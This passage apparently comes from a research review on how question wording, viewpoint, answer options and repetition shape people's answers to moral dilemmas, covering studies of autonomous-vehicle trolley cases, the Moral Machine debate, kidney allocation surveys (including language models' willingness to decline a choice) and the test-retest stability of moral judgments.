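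DeKay's best-fitting model attributes the remainder to tone. In the terms of the original problem, "400 people will not be saved" seems to strike readers as milder than "no people will be saved". An effect of tone is much harder to defend as a response to something morally relevant. One possible defence is to reject logical equivalence as a general standard for rational behaviour, as *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* does. Another comes from the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez, who argues that a person can rationally value one act differently under two descriptions. Agamemnon, for example, might see the killing of his daughter both as obedience to a goddess and as murder. But those two descriptions supply different reasons for acting, and it is hard to find a reason in "not saved" that is missing from "die".

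The other defence is that some people have no preference. Both programmes have the same expected number of survivors, and the original experiment offered no way to say that they were equally good. Someone who thinks they are can choose A in one version and D in the other without contradiction. The harm to a preference model is the same whether or not this defence is right, because the model would learn a majority preference for certainty from one questionnaire and for risk from the other.

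### "Wrong", "acceptable" and "would you"

The wording of the final question also affects the answers, but here the versions usually differ in meaning. *Moral judgment reloaded*, a study of how researchers construct moral dilemmas, describes an experiment in which people condemned actions more severely when asked whether the actions were "wrong" or "inappropriate" than when asked whether they were "forbidden" or "blameworthy". An act can be wrong without being forbidden, and someone who acts wrongly under duress may deserve little blame.

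People can sensibly give different answers when asked whether an action is acceptable and whether they would do it. In *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas*, 240 people considered 24 dilemmas. Some answered "Is it acceptable to …?" and others "Would you do …?" A close relationship with the potential victim affected what people said they would do more than it affected what they judged acceptable. For example, a parent might think it acceptable to sacrifice one person for five, but not do it if the one were their own child.

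*Beyond Trolleyology* reviews research using a model that separates people's sensitivity to moral rules from a general reluctance to act. In several studies, people gave moral rules more weight when judging whether an action was acceptable, and were more reluctant to act when deciding what they would do. Simple comparisons of overall answers had given inconsistent results, possibly because they mix the two tendencies. For a survey about machines, it is more natural to ask what should be done than what the respondent would do, since the respondent will not be the one acting.

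### "Imagine that you are the pedestrian"

*Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* (Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues, 2019) reports seven studies in the United States and Denmark, with pictures adapted from the Moral Machine. A self-driving car had to kill either its passengers or the pedestrians ahead. The researchers told some people to imagine being the passenger, some the pedestrian and some an observer. In most of the studies they also varied the time limit, allowing five seconds for "intuitive" decisions and 30 or 60 for "deliberate" ones.

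In the first study, with one passenger and one pedestrian, 32.4% of participants given the passenger's viewpoint chose to kill the pedestrian, compared with 22.8% of those given the pedestrian's. After adjustment for age, sex and driving habits, the odds of choosing to kill the pedestrian were 1.64 times as high from the passenger's viewpoint. Time pressure had a larger effect, with 21.5% choosing to kill the pedestrian under pressure and 36.5% when given longer to think (odds ratio 0.44). In the researchers' meta-analysis of the six online studies, the effect was −0.54 for time pressure and 0.21 for viewpoint.

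The online results on thinking time need some caution. The software did not enforce the time limits, so Frank and colleagues excluded people who answered too slowly in the fast condition or too quickly in the slow one. This removed almost a quarter of the sample in the first study. The remaining groups may therefore have differed in temperament as well as in time to think.

The seventh study fixed this by enforcing the limits in a Danish laboratory. There, 128 people each judged 28 dilemmas from all three viewpoints, producing 10,752 of the project's more than 12,000 decisions. The table gives the share of decisions that sacrificed the pedestrians.

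| Viewpoint | Five-second limit | 60-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 32.1% | 43.1% |
| Observer | 38.8% | 49.6% |
| Passenger | 54.9% | 57.9% |

This time viewpoint mattered more. The odds ratio was 2.87 for passenger against pedestrian and 0.71 for time pressure. Participants who switch roles may guess that the researchers expect different answers, which could have enlarged the viewpoint effect.

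Frank and colleagues call both effects biases. They suggest that quick decisions follow a simple rule against harming innocent pedestrians, while slower ones give more weight to the number of lives. The results with two passengers and one pedestrian fit this well. Among people who imagined being the pedestrian, 4.3% chose to kill the pedestrian under time pressure, but 60.0% did with more time. However, time also changed the answers when there was one life on each side, so there was no difference in numbers to weigh. And if slower answers reflect more thought about the numbers, any bias is in the quick answers, and a survey should give people time.

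Two of the other studies show that the drawing can strongly affect people's answers. Moving the passenger from the front seat to the back more than doubled the odds that respondents would choose to kill the pedestrian instead, although the car drove itself in both pictures and neither showed a steering wheel. Respondents apparently held the person in front partly responsible. This is close to a pure mistake, because the seat would matter only if the person in front were driving, and the instructions had ruled that out.

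In another study, respondents were less likely to sacrifice a pedestrian crossing at a red light than one on an ordinary crossing, the opposite of what the researchers expected. The researchers realised that people might have thought the red light was for the car. When they redrew the scene with separate lights for the car and the pedestrian, crossing on red multiplied the pedestrian's odds of being sacrificed by 3.63. Respondents to the earlier version had probably answered reasonably for a scene in which the car had the red light.

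### Do larger numbers bring the viewpoints together?

In *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021) tested whether people set aside their own position once enough lives are at stake. They randomly assigned each participant in Germany one viewpoint and asked how the car should act. Experiments 1a and 1b set one passenger's life against those of one, two, five or ten pedestrians, while Experiments 2a and 2b set one pedestrian's life against those of up to ten passengers. Experiments 1a and 2a used mainly students, and 1b and 2b repeated them with members of an online panel, whose average age was nearly 50. Each experiment had between 312 and 388 participants.

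People in the pedestrian's position were always the most willing to sacrifice the passengers, and people in the passenger's position were always the least willing. The table shows this gap as *w*, a measure of the difference between sets of proportions.

| Experiment | 1 against 1 | 1 against 2 | 1 against 5 | 1 against 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a, students, more pedestrians | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
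| 1b, panel, more pedestrians | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 2a, students, more passengers | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 2b, panel, more passengers | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

By convention, an effect size of 0.1 is small and 0.3 is medium. The values in the table understate the gap because Mayer and colleagues calculated them over all the responses in each experiment, including those outside the comparison. Using only the relevant responses raises the 0.19 in the first row to about 0.45.

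The gap narrowed clearly among the students when the choice was between five lives and one, but barely among the panel members. The gap in percentage points may have shrunk somewhat more than *w* suggests, because the same gap produces a higher *w* when nearly everyone agrees. Even so, the replication confirms the effect of viewpoint much better than it confirms the narrowing.

The shift towards saving the larger number held up in every group. Most people in the passenger's position would sacrifice the passenger to save two or more pedestrians. In a further experiment, 1,380 people considered a case with five passengers from the pedestrian's viewpoint. Of those asked directly, 41.0% wanted the car to spare them and kill the five passengers. Others answered a version that hid their individual opinions by combining the question with one about their month of birth, and the estimate was 40.1%.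 The majority who accepted their own death were therefore probably not just trying to look good.

Frank and colleagues found that their online observers gave almost the same answers as passengers, and suggested that frequent car users naturally see a crash from inside the car. In the German experiments, observers' answers were closer to those of pedestrians when more people were on the road. When more people were in the car, observers' answers fell midway between those of the two groups in the student sample and were much closer to those of passengers in the panel. This looks more like concern for the number of lives than hidden sympathy with one side.

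### When is a difference a bias?

A difference between the answers to two versions of a question is evidence that the version matters, but it doesn't show which version to trust. To choose between them, a designer has to decide what the survey is for.

If a regulator wants one rule for every car, the right rule cannot depend on which character a respondent was told to be, so favouring one's own side is a bias. The survey designer could then ask people to answer as observers, or to choose without knowing whether they will be in the car or on the road. If the regulator instead wants to know which rules passengers and pedestrians would each accept, the survey should record their self-protective answers, and the designer must decide how much weight to give each group. A sample of regular drivers does not by itself provide fair weights, even if it matches the census.

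There is also a moral argument for treating passengers and pedestrians differently. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving held that people who create the risk of a journey may not be saved at the expense of those who don't, which favours pedestrians. A designer who accepts this principle cannot treat every preference for pedestrians as self-interest or haste. However, the principle would also forbid sacrificing one pedestrian to save ten passengers, a sacrifice most of Mayer and colleagues' respondents would allow.

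The designer also needs to check how respondents understood the case. After the disease problem, the designer can ask what would happen to the other 400 people, and after a traffic dilemma, they can ask whose light was red. If the two groups answer differently, they were not judging the same case, so the difference in their choices is not evidence of a framing effect.

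## What happens when respondents may decline to choose?

A survey's list of possible answers can affect the results as much as its wording. The Moral Machine used forced choices, so visitors who thought a self-driving car should ignore people's age or gender still had to pick a group to save. In 2020, two research teams argued in print over whether those choices show that the public wants cars to discriminate. Other researchers have since offered people a third option in dilemmas about self-driving cars and kidney allocation.

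### Women, men or neither

For the first of three studies in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), Bigman and Gray recruited about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain, in samples that roughly matched each population, and kept the 2,352 who passed their attention checks. Participants answered eight questions about how self-driving cars should behave, one for each of the Moral Machine's dimensions except the choice between humans and pets. One group of 1,129 people had to choose between two answers, such as killing men to save women or killing women to save men. The other 1,223 could also answer that the car should treat the lives of men and women equally. In the first group, 87.7% chose to save the women, while 97.9% of the second group chose equal treatment.

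Because the researchers assigned people to the groups at random, these figures can be combined. At most 2.1% of people favour women when they are free not to. So at least 85.6% would save the women if forced to choose, but would prefer the car to treat both sexes equally. A forced-choice survey records all of them as favouring women.

The 87.7% is also a poor guide to how much gender mattered to them. In the Moral Machine, the preference for saving women was weak. The two options in each of its dilemmas always differed in some other way too, and visitors could decide on that basis. In Bigman and Gray's question, the options differed only in gender, so even a very slight leaning could decide the answer.

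Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except whether to save more lives or fewer. Bigman and Gray recognised that people might like this answer simply because it didn't mention killing. In their second study, with 843 Americans, the third option was that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. For gender, 92.6% still chose this option, as did 88.8% for fitness and 84.7% for social status. The main exception was legality, where 53.1% wanted the car to spare people who were obeying the law.

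In the third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars should be allowed on the road. The first car's decisions were based only on the structure of the accident, such as how many people would die and whether the car had to swerve. The second car's decisions were also based on age, gender and status. Of the respondents, 89.9% chose the first car. But this was itself a forced choice, because age, gender and status came as a package. Someone who wanted to save a child before a pensioner, but not to favour the rich, could not choose a car that used age alone. The result is therefore weak evidence about any single feature.

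Bigman and Gray's best argument is that if the Moral Machine had made visitors choose between black and white people, the combined answers might have shown a racial bias. Few people would conclude from that that the public wants racist cars, and the same caution should apply to the answers about gender and class.

### The missing word "kill"

In their reply, Awad and colleagues argued that visitors did have a way to express indifference. Every dilemma involved at least two dimensions, so someone who thought cars should ignore age could decide by whether the car had to swerve. If millions of people had done this, age would have come last among the nine preferences instead of near the top.

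The published figures make it possible to check this argument. In Bigman and Gray's first study, 77.3% wanted equal treatment for young and old. If the same share of Moral Machine visitors had ignored age, their choices would have added nothing to the AMCE for age, and the other 22.7% could have raised it to at most 0.23 by saving the younger group every time. In the second study, 61.1% wanted cars to ignore age, which gives a maximum of 0.39. The actual AMCE was 0.49. Either the visitors were keener than the survey respondents on saving the young, or many people who want cars to ignore age did not ignore it in their own choices. Since census reweighting barely changed the American ranking, the second explanation probably accounts for at least part of the gap.

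Awad and colleagues had a stronger objection about wording. In the first study, the first two answers used the word "kill" and the third did not. They pointed out that the third could just as accurately have stated that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". The second study's wording fell between these extremes, and the share choosing equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower on half of the questions. Wording may not explain the whole drop, because the second study also used a different online panel and had no British participants. Even so, the size of the majority depends on how the survey describes equality. The objection makes little difference on gender, where support for equality fell only from 97.9% to 92.6%.

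### Where the sliders started

Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from the Moral Machine itself. After making 13 decisions, visitors could agree to answer further questions, and those who did saw a page with nine sliders. The age slider had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and visitors who wanted equal treatment could leave it in the middle. The data cover 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, more than 99% of those who saw the page.

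On four dimensions, most answers clearly favoured one side: saving humans, more lives, younger people and pedestrians who were crossing legally. On another four, the most common position was the midpoint: gender, fitness, staying on course, and pedestrians against passengers. The original choices had also shown only weak preferences on these four. The two sets of answers clearly conflicted only on social status, where visitors' choices had favoured high-status characters but the most common slider position was equality. Awad and colleagues accepted that the choices may have revealed a bias that people would not want a car to act on.

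The two teams therefore disagreed less than the exchange suggests. On gender, fitness and status, both found that equality was the most common answer when people could give it. Both also found some support for sparing people who obey the law. They disagreed mainly about age.

The sliders are weakest as evidence on this point because the website started each one at a rough estimate of the visitor's preference, based on the choices the visitor had just made. With only two age dilemmas per session, the estimate could easily be wrong. Someone who had saved the younger group twice, only because the website required an answer, would probably have found the slider already set towards the young. People who adjust a number tend to stay too close to where it started, a bias known as anchoring. The starting positions could therefore have carried the effect of the forced choice into the slider data,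 which were meant to check for that effect.

Between 190,862 and 581,496 visitors moved each slider, depending on the slider, so about two-thirds left the least-used one at its starting position. Awad and colleagues repeated their analysis using only the people who had moved each slider and found the same pattern. This excludes people who ignored a slider, but also those who wanted equality and found the slider already in the middle. It still includes people who moved a slider slightly and stopped.

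Anchoring did not determine everything, because many people ended up at equality on social status even though their choices had not implied it. The preference for saving the young may well be real too, but the sliders can't show how strong it is. A comparison with sliders that started at random positions would have helped, but Awad and colleagues reported none.

### Equal treatment still needs a rule

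Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that people want impartiality, meaning that personal characteristics must not influence the decision. An instruction to "treat them equally" still leaves open where a car should steer, because several rules meet this condition and lead to different deaths. Suppose a woman is in the car's path and a man is standing to one side. A car that always stays on course will kill the woman. This is impartial because her gender played no part, but she had no chance of surviving. A random draw would give each of them an even chance. With three people on one side and one on the other, a random draw would expose the three to the same risk as the one, while a rule of saving the most lives would protect the three.

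Paulo and colleagues tested three such rules with 102 people. Each participant answered nine questions, about a child and an elderly person, a doctor and a homeless person, and a man and a woman. They could always sacrifice one type of person, always sacrifice the other, or follow the rule offered in that question. The rule was inaction, a random draw or alternation, in which cars would take turns between killing one type of person and the other. Participants chose inaction 76.1% of the time when it was offered, a random draw 67.0% and alternation 61.1%. They never had to choose between the rules, so these figures measure how each compares with discrimination, and a direct vote might rank them differently.

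The type of dilemma mattered more. Participants chose an impartial rule in 89.5% of answers about gender and 73.5% about status, but only 41.2% about age. In the other 58.8% of answers about age, they chose to save the child. The table shows the results for gender and age alongside the two earlier ones.

| Third option | Survey | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the two groups equally | 2020, first study | 97.9% | 77.3% |
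| Decide whom to kill without considering personal features | 2020, second study | 92.6% | 61.1% |
| Inaction, random draw or alternation | 2025 | 89.5% | 41.2% |

The samples differ and the last one is small, so the exact drops are only rough estimates. But support for ignoring age falls sharply as the third option becomes more specific about what the car will do, while support for ignoring gender hardly changes. The 2025 wording also largely addresses the complaint about the missing word. The alternation option, for instance, stated outright that the car would sometimes kill the doctor and sometimes the homeless person.

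*Deliberately Prejudiced Self-driving Vehicles Elicit the Most Outrage*, a 2021 paper by Julian De Freitas and Mina Cikara, starts from the contrast between forced and unconstrained choices and examines how people react to a car's programming. According to Paulo and colleagues' summary, people were more outraged by cars that deliberately killed members of a particular group than by cars that chose at random, even when the victims were not from the group they favoured. A person might therefore choose to save a child over an elderly person in a survey and still object to a car programmed to kill the elderly.

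De Freitas and Cikara interpret this as a preference for randomness. Paulo and colleagues reply that people may have liked the random draw only because it was the one impartial option. Their own study supports this explanation, since inaction was popular even though it involves no chance.

Some people want a random draw even when more people would die on average. Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz (2021), in *Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas*, asked 389 Americans about an empty self-driving car that must kill either one bystander or two. While 67.6% chose to kill the one, 30.6% wanted a random draw, which raises expected deaths from 1 to 1.5. Another 372 people considered an algorithm that could send a specialist to only one of two COVID-19 patients, a 50-year-old with a 75% chance of survival or a 59-year-old with an 85% chance. Of these, 51.1% chose the draw.

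The draw was more popular when it was harder to say which outcome was better, as expected if people used it to settle close cases. But that can't explain the answers about the bystanders, where one outcome was plainly less deadly. A separate group of 72 German students rated the morality of three people who had faced a similar choice over money. Half gave their highest rating to the person who had left it to chance, so many people seem to think a random draw is the right thing to do, not just a way to avoid a difficult question.

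### Flipping a coin for a kidney

The next problem is how to count the answers of people who decline to choose. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) gave two groups of American workers on Mechanical Turk the same 15 pairs of kidney patients, described by age, drinking habits and number of dependants. One group of 60 people had to pick a patient. The other group, of 62, could also flip a coin, and did so in 275 of 930 answers (30%).

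In one comparison, 54 of the 60 people who had to choose gave the kidney to the same patient. Among those who could flip a coin instead, 22 chose that patient, 5 chose the other and 35 flipped. Most people in the second group preferred not to choose, which the apparent near-consensus in the first group does not show.

Neither discarding the flips nor counting each one as half a vote for each patient reproduces the forced choices. Over all 15 pairs, the more popular patient received 83.4% of the votes in the forced group. In the other group, their share was 88.7% without the flips and 77.3% with half-votes. To reach 83.4%, about 71% of the flips would have to go to the more popular patient. This suggests that many people who flip lean towards one patient but would rather not choose. The evidence is a little weaker than the researchers' statistical test implies, because the test treats all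 the answers as independent although each person gave 15.

McElfresh and colleagues show how forcing respondents to choose can lead to unfairness. Suppose two patients differ only in that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. In the researchers' studies, people who had to choose overwhelmingly favoured the lighter drinker, but most would flip a coin if they could. An algorithm that learned only from the forced choices would put the heavier drinker at a disadvantage that most respondents did not want.

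In a second study, the researchers tested several explanations of why people flip. The usual one is that the two patients seem almost equally deserving. If *d* is the difference between their scores and λ is the person's willingness to flip, this explanation gives

$$P(\text{flip}) = \frac{e^{\lambda}}{e^{\lambda}+e^{d}+e^{-d}}$$

With λ = 1, the probability of flipping is 58% when the patients have equal scores and 27% when their scores differ by 2. In other versions, people flip when both patients are too deserving to reject, when neither is deserving enough to choose, or when each is better than the other in some respect.

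The researchers fitted these models separately to 106 people who had each judged 40 random pairs and flipped at least once. The near-equality model performed best for 29 people, the model in which both patients are very deserving for 22, and a neural network with no built-in explanation for 30. Each model was trained on only 20 answers, so any one person's classification is unreliable. But near-equality was clearly not everyone's reason for flipping, and researchers cannot distinguish the reasons if a coin flip is the only alternative to choosing a patient.

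### Do language models flip the coin?

Language models from 2024 and 2025 rarely declined to choose. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, John Dickerson and colleagues gave several of them, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, kidney dilemmas from the earlier research and let them flip a coin instead of choosing. Claude 3.5 Haiku flipped most often, but still much less often than people had.

The researchers then replaced the coin with a reason for not choosing: both patients deserved the kidney, neither did, they were too similar, or the model needed more information. The models still rarely chose this option, although the wording changed how often some of them did. The researchers gave these versions only to the models, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have reacted to the change.

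Further training on human answers made the models less decisive. The researchers trained four smaller open models on 3,960 answers from McElfresh and colleagues' participants, 30 from each of 132 people, and tested them on each person's remaining ten answers. When the models could flip a coin instead of choosing a patient, the best model's accuracy rose from 45% to 66%, about the same as a simple decision tree trained on the same data. None of the models had flipped the coin before this training. Afterwards they did so often, but more than 60% of their flips came where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed over 75% of the cases where the person had flipped.

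The models' errors may be partly due to their inputs, which described the patients but not the person answering. People flip for different reasons. If one participant flips when the patients are similar and another when both patients have children, a single model can learn roughly how often people flip without being able to predict when a given person will.

### What a forced choice can measure

Forced choices between options with several attributes measure relative weights well. Bigman and Gray's separate questions cannot show whether someone who favours children would let two elderly people die to save one child. A conjoint experiment can estimate this because it sets the attributes against each other. The Moral Machine's AMCEs of 0.49 for age and 0.06 for staying on course are good evidence that age influenced its visitors' choices much more than staying on course did.

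When a survey forces respondents to choose, saving the younger group is not evidence that they think age should count. Two people might both save the younger group whenever nothing else seems important, one because she believes driverless cars should protect the young, and the other only because the survey demands an answer, though he believes cars should ignore age. Their answers are identical, so any model trained on them will give age the same weight for both. Adding more dilemmas of the same kind won't separate them, because they disagree about what a car may take into account, and they can't express that disagreement by choosing between two groups of victims.

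An average weight of zero on age could mean that everyone ignores age, or that half the people favour the young and the other half the old. A car that ignored age would suit everyone in the first case but hardly anyone in the second.

A third option can reveal these differences if it states clearly what would happen. It can't replace the forced choice, because a car that ignores gender and status still has to hit someone. Once a regulator has decided which attributes are acceptable, forced choices are still a reasonable way to find out how people would weigh them, for example how many extra lives would justify swerving into someone who was crossing legally.

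## How often do people contradict their own earlier answers?

Order, wording and the list of possible answers all affect what people choose, but people also give different answers when the question stays the same. To measure this, researchers have to ask the same person a question more than once, or check whether that person's answers to related questions are consistent. Most of the evidence comes from studies of kidney allocation, trolley problems and medical treatment.

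### Four tests of consistency

The most direct test is to repeat a question later in the same session. A different answer may mean that the respondent made a mistake, lost concentration or found the choice so close that either answer would do. Some people will remember their first answer and repeat it, so careful researchers disguise the repetition by swapping the two options and shuffling their attributes. The swap also exposes respondents who look consistent only because they always click the option on the left.

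When a survey repeats a question days or weeks later, people are less likely to remember their first answer. However, things that vary from day to day, such as mood, tiredness and second thoughts, can also affect the second answer. A changed answer doesn't show which of these was responsible.

Researchers can test whether a person's choices are transitive without repeating a question. Someone who chooses patient A over B and B over C should also choose A over C. If they choose C over A, their three answers form a cycle, which no ranking of the patients can reproduce. A Bradley–Terry model cannot represent a cycle because it gives every patient a single score, which always implies a ranking. But the test is lenient. Three two-way choices have eight possible outcomes, and only two are cycles, so a person who answers at random will pass 75% of the time.

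Researchers can also offer a choice in which one option is better in every respect. Anyone who picks the worse option has probably misread the question or stopped reading, though they may instead value an attribute differently from the survey's designer. Someone answering at random will pass half the time, and passing does not show how a person handles a hard choice.

A respondent who follows one simple rule can pass all four tests. The tests also do not detect contradictions between answers to different ways of asking. *Moral preference reversals*, by Landy, Lemli and colleagues, found in six studies that people can reverse their view of which of two actions is more moral when the task changes.

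When a question comes up many times, researchers can calculate a person's response stability:

$$\text{response stability} = \frac{\text{number of times the person gave their most frequent answer}}{\text{number of times they answered the question}}$$

Someone who gives the kidney to patient A in eight of ten sessions and to patient B in the other two has a response stability of 80%. The minimum is 50%, because one of the two answers must make up at least half the total. Someone who chose by coin toss would average about 62% over ten sessions, because ten tosses usually don't split evenly.

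When a person answers each question only twice, it is simpler to report how often the two answers match. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes this measure for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training of language models on people's ratings. Chance alone would produce a score of about 0.5. On a scale from 0 to 100, two ratings can count as a match if they are within, say, 15 points of each other.

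Response stability, the share of a person's answers that are their more common choice, is easy to confuse with the chance that two of their answers match, and stability gives the higher number. If a person chooses A over B with a probability of 0.8 each time, their stability over many sessions is about 80%. But two of their answers match only if both are A or both are B, which has a probability of 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%.

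### The same kidney patients, session after session

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to judge 60 pairs of kidney patients in each of ten sessions over two weeks. They recruited participants through Prolific, an online research platform, and analysed answers only from those who gave at least 300, which left 19 of 30 people in Study One and 52 of 82 in Study Two. Study One described each patient by the decades of life they would gain, their child dependants, their past drinking and their past crimes. Study Two used years of life gained, elderly dependants, time on the waiting list, expected working hours and obesity.

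The same six pairs appeared in every session, once per session in Study One and twice in Study Two. The researchers chose three to be easy and three to divide opinion. They also varied the patients' positions and the order of the attributes to make repeated pairs harder to recognise.

In one of the easy cases in Study Two, the first patient would gain 20 years of life and the second five. The first also had more elderly dependants, had waited longer and was a healthier weight. Only working hours favoured the second. In one of the contested cases, the first patient would gain ten years, had one elderly dependant, had waited five years, could work 20 hours a week and was underweight. The second would gain 20 years, had no dependants, had waited three years, could work 40 hours and was obese. Participants chose the first patient 52.9% of the time.

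Average response stability in Study Two was between 99.0% and 99.6% on the easy cases, and 85.8%, 86.4% and 87.9% on the contested ones. In Study One it was about 99% on the easy cases, and 95.3%, 93.9% and 89.7% on the three the researchers had expected to be controversial, though only the last of these really divided people.

On the contested cases in Study Two, some people always gave the same answer to a repeated case, while others split their answers evenly. Only five of the 52 people were consistent on all six cases. Misclicks probably explain little of this inconsistency, because a window asked people to confirm each choice and they went back on less than 2% of the repeated cases.

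The 99% figure is almost no help in understanding individual views, because nearly everyone chose the same patient in the easy cases. A person's answer would match a stranger's about as often as it matched their own earlier one. The contested cases are more informative. A calculation from the published averages and standard deviations gives a match rate of roughly 80% for two answers by the same person, compared with 50% to 60% for two answers by different people. People wavered on these cases, but most clearly had a leaning of their own.

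### Close calls

Boerstler and colleagues tested three possible causes of the instability. One was that people answered too fast, in which case slower answers should have been more stable. But average stability in Study Two was 93.1% over all answers to the repeated cases and 92.1% over those that took at least nine seconds. On the contested cases, people took longer when they departed from their usual choice. In the case where opinion was almost evenly split, those departures took an average of 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 seconds for usual choices.

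The difficulty of comparing many attributes at once can't explain the main pattern. One of the easy cases differed in all five attributes, just like the three contested ones, and its stability was 99.0%. In Study One, cases with three differences were less stable than cases with four. The number of differences may still have some influence, since six repeated cases per study are too few to rule it out.

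The best explanation for the changed answers was that the two patients seemed almost equally deserving. The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person's answers, used it to score both patients in every repeated case and compared the gap between the scores with that person's stability. On the contested cases in Study Two, people were more stable when the gap was larger, with a correlation of 0.43. This explains why a case can be easy even when the patients differ in five ways, if nearly all the differences favour the same patient. It also fits the longer response times, since people tend to hesitate over close decisions.

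The Bradley–Terry formula predicts this pattern. A person should choose the higher-scoring patient 95% of the time if the scores differ by 3, but only 62% of the time if they differ by 0.5. Close cases also reveal the most about how a person weighs one attribute against another, so a designer can't leave them out.

A correlation of 0.43 leaves most of the variation unexplained, and the study did not vary closeness experimentally. The method is also slightly circular, because the researchers estimated the scores from all of a person's answers, including those to the repeated cases. Giving different answers to the same case would therefore have brought its two scores closer together. However, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) left the repeated cases out when estimating the scores and still found the link in a study of 404 people.

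### One person, several models

Most of the pairs in each session were new, so Boerstler and colleagues could not directly compare people's answers to those pairs across sessions. Instead, they trained a separate model on each session and used it to predict the person's choice in every possible pair of patients, 5.76 million pairs in Study Two. They then counted how often two models made the same prediction. The table shows the average agreement for random forests, a type of model that combines many decision trees.

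| Models compared | Study One | Study Two |
|---|---|---|
| Different sessions of the same person | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| Different sessions of a simulated person who never wavers | 88.3% | 88.6% |
| Different people | 75.2% | 73.4% |

The simulated person was necessary because 60 answers are too few to determine anyone's rule exactly, so even a perfectly consistent person would not produce 100% agreement. In Study Two, the simulated person always gave the kidney to the patient who had waited longer. If the waiting times were equal, they chose by the number of elderly dependants, and so on down a fixed list.

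Boerstler and colleagues took the gap between 80% and 89% as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next. But the simulated person also makes no mistakes. Someone with fixed priorities who sometimes chose differently in close cases would also give inconsistent answers across sessions. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have needed a second simulation with fixed priorities and random errors.

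The researchers were also surprised that people agreed with themselves only about six percentage points more than with others. That figure is probably an underestimate. To compare different people, they trained each model on all of a person's sessions, up to 600 answers instead of 60. Models trained on more data contain less random error, which would have raised the agreement between different people. The repeated contested cases are a fairer comparison, and there the gap was at least 20 points.

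### Trolley problems a week apart

Unlike the kidney surveys, in which someone always receives the organ, sacrificial dilemmas ask whether a person should act at all. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave 288 people, nearly all of them British, six dilemmas in which causing one death would save five people. Participants answered on a scale from 1, "definitely should do it", to 7, "definitely should not do it", with 4 meaning "neither". Six to eight days later they rated the same dilemmas in the same order, so order can't explain the changes in their answers.

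On average, 49% of people changed their rating of a dilemma when they rated it again, and 14% crossed the midpoint. Those who did moved by an average of 3.6 points, so these were often large reversals. About another 11% moved onto or off the midpoint. The correlation between the first and second ratings was 0.66, where 1 would mean that the second ratings followed the first exactly.

The dilemma with the most reversals, at 20%, was about diverting poisonous gas from a room with five workers into a room with one. A version of Push set on a footbridge had a reversal rate of 10%. People's condemnation of pushing seems to be stable both over a week and when the question order changes.

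The reversals were spread across more than half of the participants. Over the six dilemmas, 46% never reversed, 33% reversed once and 16% twice.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also tested whether people reversed their verdicts because they had reconsidered, in which case the new verdicts should have lasted. When 241 participants returned for a third round, those who had reversed their view of a dilemma had almost five times the odds of reversing it again. Only 19% of the reversals came from participants who said they had changed their mind about the dilemma after thinking about or discussing it. People don't always know why their answers changed, but both results suggest that most reversals were not lasting changes of mind.

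### Repeated choices about health

Health economists have much more experience with repeated questions. In their discrete choice experiments, which resemble conjoint experiments, people choose between treatments or health states whose attributes vary. In *Test-Retest Reliability of Discrete Choice Experiment for Valuations of QLU-C10D Health States*, members of the public in Germany and France made 16 choices between health states described by 11 attributes, then repeated the task four to six weeks later. Their answers matched 80.2% of the time in Germany and 70.6% in France. In *Discrete choice experiment with duration versus time trade-off*, which described health in a different way, answers matched 76.4% of the time.

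Other surveys repeat a single question within one session. In *Understanding rational non-adherence to medications*, 77% of 161 Australians gave the same answer twice. The figure was only 57.9% in *Understanding depression treatment and perinatal service preferences of Kenyan pregnant adolescents*, where respondents could choose either of two services or neither. Yet the share choosing each option hardly changed, because switches in opposite directions largely cancelled out.

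A group's average answers can stay mostly the same even during a pandemic. In *Stability of Stated Preferences*, Luyten and Kessels (2023) asked people in Flanders which vaccination programmes deserved public money, first in December 2019 and again during the lockdown of April 2020. The 612 people who took part both times gave less weight to preventing deaths in the second survey, but no other change in their average priorities was statistically significant. Because the study compared averages, it doesn't show how many individuals answered differently.

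Cycles are less common than changed answers. In *Transitivity in health utility measurement*, Schmidt and Stolpe (2011) had 98 students in Germany choose between health prospects that differed in the risk of immediate death, the years of life remaining and the number of days with migraine each week. Each student compared three prospects in pairs, then did the same with another three. They made some of the choices at the start of a class and the rest at the end. Six students produced a cycle in the first set and eight in the second.

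With these prospects, anyone who simply counted how many attributes favoured each option would choose in a cycle. Only one student in the first set and two in the second showed that cycle. Schmidt and Stolpe concluded that the remaining cycles were probably random errors, although there were too few for a sensitive test.

Their result is compatible with the results from repeated questions, although it sounds more reassuring. Suppose a student has a firm ranking and gives the wrong answer with probability *e* in each choice. The probability that three answers form a cycle is then *e*(1 − *e*), and the probability that two answers to the same question differ is twice as high, at 2*e*(1 − *e*). Students who produce cycles 6% to 8% of the time would therefore change their answer to a repeated question about 12% to 16% of the time.

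Some cycles occur even when the questions have factual answers. *Ordering motivation and Likert scale ratings* reports cycles in 8% of sets of three comparisons about people's motives, and in 2.6% of sets about age, height and weight. It is therefore unrealistic to expect no errors on moral questions.

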